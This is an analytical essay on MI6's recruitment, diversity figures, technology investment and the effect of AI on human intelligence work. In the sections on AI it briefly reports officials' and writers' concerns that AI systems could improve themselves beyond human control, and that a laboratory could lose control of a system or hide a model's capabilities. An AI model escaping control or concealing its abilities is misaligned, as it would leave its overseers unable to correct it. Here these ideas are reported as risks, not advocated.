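Anthony Vinci thinks that people spying on people is only one stage in the history of espionage. He was an intelligence officer in Iraq and later the first chief technology officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. In CNAS's *The Coming Revolution in Intelligence Affairs* (2020), he predicted that "machines will spy on machines" to learn what other machines are doing or planning. According to CSET's *AI, Autonomous Systems, and Espionage*, a summary of a later discussion, he expected machines to consume intelligence, make decisions with it and become its targets, as well as collect and analyse it.

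Automated decision-making would challenge Younger's case for human agents more fundamentally than the difficulty of meeting them does. He argued that agents are needed because people have intentions which outsiders must understand. If software chose an opponent's targets or moved its forces, an agent close to the minister might know the policy and still be unable to say what the system would do next. Officers would need to learn how the system behaved, and they couldn't do so by building trust with it as they would with a person. They could still recruit the engineer who built it, so human agents would keep some value, but more for technical access than for insight into a leader's mind.

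Vinci has since expanded the argument into a book, *The Fourth Intelligence Revolution*. In an interview with Kalb (2025), he compared intelligence to finance. Traders used to read everything they could about a company before buying its shares, he said, but hedge funds then found that machines could take in the same information and trade on it better and faster. Small Wars Journal's *The New Era of Global Espionage* (2026) introduced a later podcast interview with him about the book.

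Vinci's analogy with traders is almost the same as Mulligan's with gamblers, except that Vinci's ends when the machines win and Mulligan's continues until everyone has the machines. Mulligan's ending suits espionage better, though neither analogy explains why. A hedge fund works mostly from information it may lawfully obtain, and the law forbids it to trade on secrets bought from a company insider, whereas an agent-runner's whole job is to obtain secrets from insiders. Vinci's comparison is therefore a much stronger case against needing the analyst who reads reports at a desk than against needing the source who supplies unpublished information.

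Mulligan cites Ignatius for the harsher view that new technology threatens the whole business of human intelligence. The Cipher Brief's *Why Human Intelligence Matters More in an AI World* instead predicts that the case officer "will matter more than ever". Vinci, an investment fund director and an author promoting a thesis, has money and reputation at stake, and Mulligan has a former profession to defend.

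AI is also moving into the case officer's work. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that agencies should rebuild human intelligence around AI or risk becoming irrelevant to the officials they serve. It would keep an accountable person in charge of decisions to recruit an agent, task them or put them at serious risk. Mulligan, who would go less far, suggests that an AI handle the first conversation with strangers who walk into an embassy offering secrets, most of whom are fantasists, frauds or plants. He also cites experiments in which leading models rivalled people, in limited settings, at persuasion, which is central to the officer's job. But convincing a frightened official to commit treason and keep at it for ten years is much harder than writing a persuasive paragraph in an experiment. Mulligan writes mainly about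 what services should do, and makes few claims about what they already do.

The better evidence from 2026 concerns the theft of secrets by computer. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Metreweli saying that defenders were racing to patch vulnerabilities that AI had discovered. A flaw that lets an attacker shut down a system can often let a spy read its contents. If AI keeps finding such flaws faster than defenders can fix them, governments will have fewer documents that only an insider can reach. Human agents would still have an advantage in reaching computers cut off from any network and in learning what leaders never write down.

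### From a tool to a danger

In 2018, Younger treated AI partly as a tool, which he called machine learning, and partly as the setting in which MI6 would have to work. Five years later, Moore still described it mostly as a tool, although he expected ministers to ask for intelligence on hostile states' reckless uses of it. In her first speech as chief, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, Metreweli (2025) promised to use AI to "augment, not replace, our human skills".

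In her Doha speech a year later, she treated AI as a potentially catastrophic danger in its own right. The Straits Times' *MI6 chief warns on Russia and AI threats* (2026) reported that, besides the weapons risks, MI6 was watching for AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure and on the cryptography that society depends on. Most of these risks involve people misusing AI, but she also spoke of "imminent recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. She said there must be ways to stop their abilities from growing beyond human control, according to AsiaOne's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). Younger had set aside that possibility in 2021 with the words "at least not yet".

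Metreweli (2026), in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, counted trust, truth and human agency among MI6's most precious assets, and did not conclude that human sources mattered less. She said that technology "makes deception cheap", which is close to Mulligan's argument about noise. She too was speaking for an organisation whose work depends on people.

If AI is the danger, though, MI6 needs agents for a new task, finding out whether a foreign laboratory has lost control of a system or is hiding what its newest model can do. Mulligan lists such incidents among the things case officers should learn to recognise. He adds that many people who work on AI have doubts about it that a recruiter could appeal to. He thinks some of them would care far less about the rivalry between America and China than about the risk that AI might destroy humanity.

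In Doha, Metreweli called for developers from Silicon Valley to Shanghai to let independent testers examine their models before release, and for crisis hotlines with China. Both would let governments learn openly some of what they might otherwise send an agent to find out.

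## Recruiting technical skill and a wider range of people

Better equipment can help officers avoid the surveillance that exposes them and their agents, but only if someone at MI6 understands the equipment well enough to use it in ways an opponent has not foreseen. This is why Younger called the most profound consequence of the technological challenge "a human one".

Younger wanted recruits with more technical skill, but he put more weight on people with "new perspectives". He argued that because the problems were new, long experience was a poorer guide to them, and newcomers would "often be better equipped" to solve them than veterans like himself. When he was a student, the radical idea in computer science was that computers would soon communicate with each other. He therefore thought leaders should give authority to the people closest to a problem, and he told the students that MI6 would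 trust them to use their talents. He said he lost the most sleep over the risk of failing to make full use of the talent in MI6 and in the country.

Younger's claim about newcomers is the weakest part of his argument. A recent graduate may well know more than the chief about how a phone can be used to track its owner, but is unlikely to be better at judging whether a frightened source is lying. MI6's experience with unprepared officers after 2001 is also a reason to train people thoroughly before delegating to them, but Younger did not connect the two points.

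### Diversity as a way to get better results

At St Andrews, Younger defended diversity on practical grounds, arguing that MI6's missions would go better if people from more backgrounds tried more approaches to hard problems. He had made a fuller case in private evidence in November 2016, which Parliament published in the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Diversity and Inclusion in the UK Intelligence Community* (2018). He started with legitimacy, saying that MI6 should "physically resemble the country we serve" and avoid looking like a detached elite. He then blamed much of the intelligence failure over Iraq on groupthink, which he thought more likely among similar people. Last, he said he was "mesmerised by the operational possibilities" of the languages and cultural knowledge that British families already had.

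The argument from languages is the easiest to believe. An officer who grew up with an agent's language and customs has an advantage in winning the agent's trust. An MI6 recruitment officer told the Committee of "numerous examples" in which an officer's ethnic, cultural or religious background had helped, though the published account describes none.

It is harder to show that recruiting a wider range of people reduces groupthink. People of different ethnic backgrounds can still share a university, a training course and a wish to please the minister, and similar people can argue fiercely if their boss allows it. As evidence, the Committee cited a study by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that companies with the most ethnically diverse executive teams were 33% more likely to do well on profitability. The Committee thought the figures "speak for themselves", but they are weak evidence about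 groupthink, because successful companies may find it easier to attract a wide range of people, and profit is a poor stand-in for a correct judgement about Iraqi weapons.

MI6's own files would provide better evidence. The service could compare how often mixed and uniform teams recruited the agents they wanted, or how often their judgements proved right, but it would have to count the failures too. It could do this in secret and show the Committee the results. The Committee's nine recommendations asked for better data on who worked in the agencies, but not for such a test.

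Younger's two recruitment aims can also conflict. The Committee cited research finding that women made up 8% of the British cyber security workforce, and all the agencies had trouble recruiting women to technical posts. If MI6 hires mainly from existing specialists, a growing cyber directorate will bring in more men.

### MI6's workforce at the time of the speech

MI6 was already expanding. BBC News had reported in September 2016 that MI6 would grow from about 2,500 staff to nearly 3,500 by 2020. MI6 did not confirm the figure, and the Guardian disputed it. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) gives 3,673 full-time-equivalent staff in March 2022 and 3,753 a year later, so the BBC was about right on the scale of the growth, though MI6 may not have reached that size by 2020.

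The share of that growth that went to the cyber directorate is unknown. Younger called it the fastest-growing directorate but gave no numbers, and a small directorate can grow quickly and still be small. The annual report groups "cyber and access generation" with counter-terrorism and other operations in a single category, which accounted for 36.3% of MI6's effort in March 2023.

The 2018 diversity report had firmer figures on who worked there. They cover 2016–17, with the whole Civil Service for comparison:

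| | Women, all staff | Women, senior grades | Ethnic minority, all staff | Ethnic minority, senior grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI6 | 38.9% | 24.0% | 7.7% | 0% |
| MI5 | 42.2% | 31.3% | 8.6% | 0% |
| GCHQ | 35.2% | 27.0% | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| Civil Service | 54% | 41.6% | 11.6% | 7% |

The Intelligence and Security Committee called the figures for ethnic minorities in senior grades "lamentable". At MI6, 7.6% of staff had not declared their ethnicity, so the true ethnic minority share may have been a little higher than recorded, but about 14% of British citizens came from ethnic minorities. The senior grades matter most for Younger's argument about groupthink, since junior recruits do little to change discussions that only senior staff attend.

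St Andrews was an odd place for Younger to appeal for a wider range of recruits, because by his own account it already supplied a "surprisingly large number" of MI6's officers. He said he particularly wanted to reach "young people who have never seen themselves in MI6", and that his message was for students in every school, college and university. But the main news agencies led on Russia, so the students in the hall heard the appeal most clearly, though they probably needed it least.

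### Buying into technology companies

MI6 can't hire every engineer it would like to, because private companies want the same people. One way round this is to invest in those companies, which is the purpose of the National Security Strategic Investment Fund that Younger mentioned. The government set it up with the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank. According to the bank's *National Security Strategic Investment Fund*, the fund invests in start-ups whose technology has both commercial and security uses, and it serves the whole national security and defence community. The bank provides the fund's operational support and investment platform, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2025).

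The fund was new when Younger spoke. The Chancellor had announced it in the autumn 2017 budget with £85 million, and in September 2018, ten weeks before the lecture, the British Business Bank (2018) invited venture capital managers to apply for money from it and other investors to consider investing alongside. In Parallel Parliament's *National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026), the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said that the fund usually joins other investors at the seed or Series A stage, when a young company first sells shares to outsiders, and that it tends to take a minority stake and let another investor lead the deal. This gives the government an early look at a technology and a chance to shape it, but a small shareholder has little say over whom the company sells to.

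*Working with financial institutions*, by the defence trade body ADS, reports that the fund's investments will rise from £20 million to £100 million. ADS does not give a period, but the lower figure is well below the fund's original £85 million, so these are probably yearly amounts. If so, the fund will soon invest more in a year than it had in total when Younger praised it as a completely different type of partnership. It was new for Britain, but the CIA had backed a similar investment firm, In-Q-Tel, since 1999.

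### What changed, and what was already changing

Most of the reforms that listeners might credit to Younger's speech had started before it. In March 2015 the Intelligence and Security Committee found that women held 19% of senior posts in the intelligence agencies, according to RUSI's *Diversity in the UK's Intelligence Agencies*. By May 2016 the government and all three agencies had "wholeheartedly agreed" that diversity would produce a better response to threats, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2016). Younger made the same argument, that diversity improves results, at St Andrews two and a half years later.

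Recruiters had changed their methods too. The MI6 recruitment officer said that ten years earlier the team asked about applicants, "would they fit in?", which in hindsight probably meant "were they like the people already there?" By 2017 MI6 had run advertisements with ethnic minority actors, and the agencies were advertising in lifestyle magazines and on social media. MI6 had also revived the "tap on the shoulder", a quiet approach to a promising candidate. The practice was once associated with Oxford and Cambridge, but MI6 was now using it in places like Coventry and Leeds.

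The nationality rules changed once before the speech and once after it. MI6 used to require applicants' parents to have substantial ties to Britain. Early in 2018 it dropped this requirement for British applicants whose parents came from the European Economic Area, the Commonwealth or the closest intelligence allies, according to the UK Government's *Government response to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament Report* (2018). Most dual nationals could also keep their second nationality. The second change, recorded in the agencies' annual reporting for 2022–23, removed the requirement for a parent to be British or from an approved country. Until then, the rules could exclude a British applicant whose parents were both Iranian or Chinese citizens, even though that applicant might have had exactly the knowledge that "mesmerised" Younger. Vetting could still put such applicants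 off, since it took considerably longer for anyone with family overseas, according to evidence the Committee heard in its 2018 inquiry.

In February 2021 Moore publicly apologised for MI6's former bar on gay staff. The bar, which ended careers, lasted until 1991 and rested on the belief that being gay was incompatible with intelligence work. By apologising, Moore made clear to applicants that this belief had been wrong.

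Recruitment has changed most clearly since the speech. People from ethnic minorities made up 9.1% of MI6's new staff in 2016–17 and 22% in 2022–23, and the Intelligence and Security Committee noted that the later figure was above their share of the population. MI5 also reached 22% that year, and MI5 and GCHQ changed the parental rule along with MI6. A policy shared by all three agencies explains these changes better than Younger's speech does.

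The workforce as a whole has changed much less. SIS's *Gender & Ethnicity Pay Gap* (2025) puts ethnic minority staff at 9.3% in March 2024, against 7.7% in the 2018 report. The actual rise may be smaller, because the 2024 percentages for white and minority staff add up to 100 and so seem to leave out anyone who did not declare their ethnicity. Calculated the same way, the earlier figure is 8.3%, which would make the rise one percentage point in about seven years.

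That is hard to reconcile with the recruitment figures. If new staff made up a tenth of the workforce each year and 22% of them came from ethnic minorities, the minority share of all staff should rise by more than a percentage point a year, unless minority staff were leaving faster than others. Perhaps 2022–23 was exceptional, or new staff made up less than a tenth of the workforce. The number of recruits is blacked out in the published reports, so outsiders can't tell.

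Progress towards the top has been even slower. The share of ethnic minority staff in the best-paid quarter of the workforce has not changed, and their average hourly pay was 9.4% below that of white staff in 2024, a wider gap than the year before. Recruiting many junior staff from a minority group can widen such a gap even if everyone is paid fairly for the same job. Women's average pay was 7.9% below men's, which SIS partly explained by reporting that women were 63% of those joining at the most junior grade but only 34% of those joining one grade higher. Women's share of senior posts had reached 27% by September 2018, before the lecture, and their share of the best-paid quarter has risen gradually since.

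### A technologist becomes chief

Metreweli's appointment in 2025 fit both parts of Younger's appeal, since she was the first woman to lead MI6 and had been its head of technology, the post known as Q. She described that job as turning emerging technologies "from threats to opportunities". By her own account she had spent nearly three decades in intelligence work, recruiting and running agents in hostile territory, so a recruitment drive in 2018 does not explain her rise. Her promotion does suggest that MI6's leadership now values technical experience, at least in someone who has also run agents.

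In her December 2025 speech, Metreweli asked for more technical skill than Younger did. Younger's teams put data scientists beside agent-runners, and each could remain a specialist. Metreweli wanted mastery of technology in "the mindset of every officer", and said MI6 would become "as fluent in Python", a programming language, as in its many foreign languages. An officer who can write a little code can better judge what a database could reveal about an agent and when to doubt a specialist's reassurance.

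Taken literally, though, the standard would shrink the pool of recruits that both chiefs wanted to widen, because few people are good at winning a stranger's trust, speaking Arabic or Russian, and programming. MI6 would have to teach recruits some of these skills, and Metreweli did not say how. She still listed linguists, case officers and behavioural experts among the people she wanted, which suggests that "fluent" was partly a figure of speech.

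MI6 also has older technical problems that officers fluent in technology won't solve alone. In 2022–23 its main programme for data, communications and technical operations was rated "red" for the risk of running short of resources, as it had been the year before. Delays in preparing to move its systems to a cloud platform cost an estimated £16.9 million.
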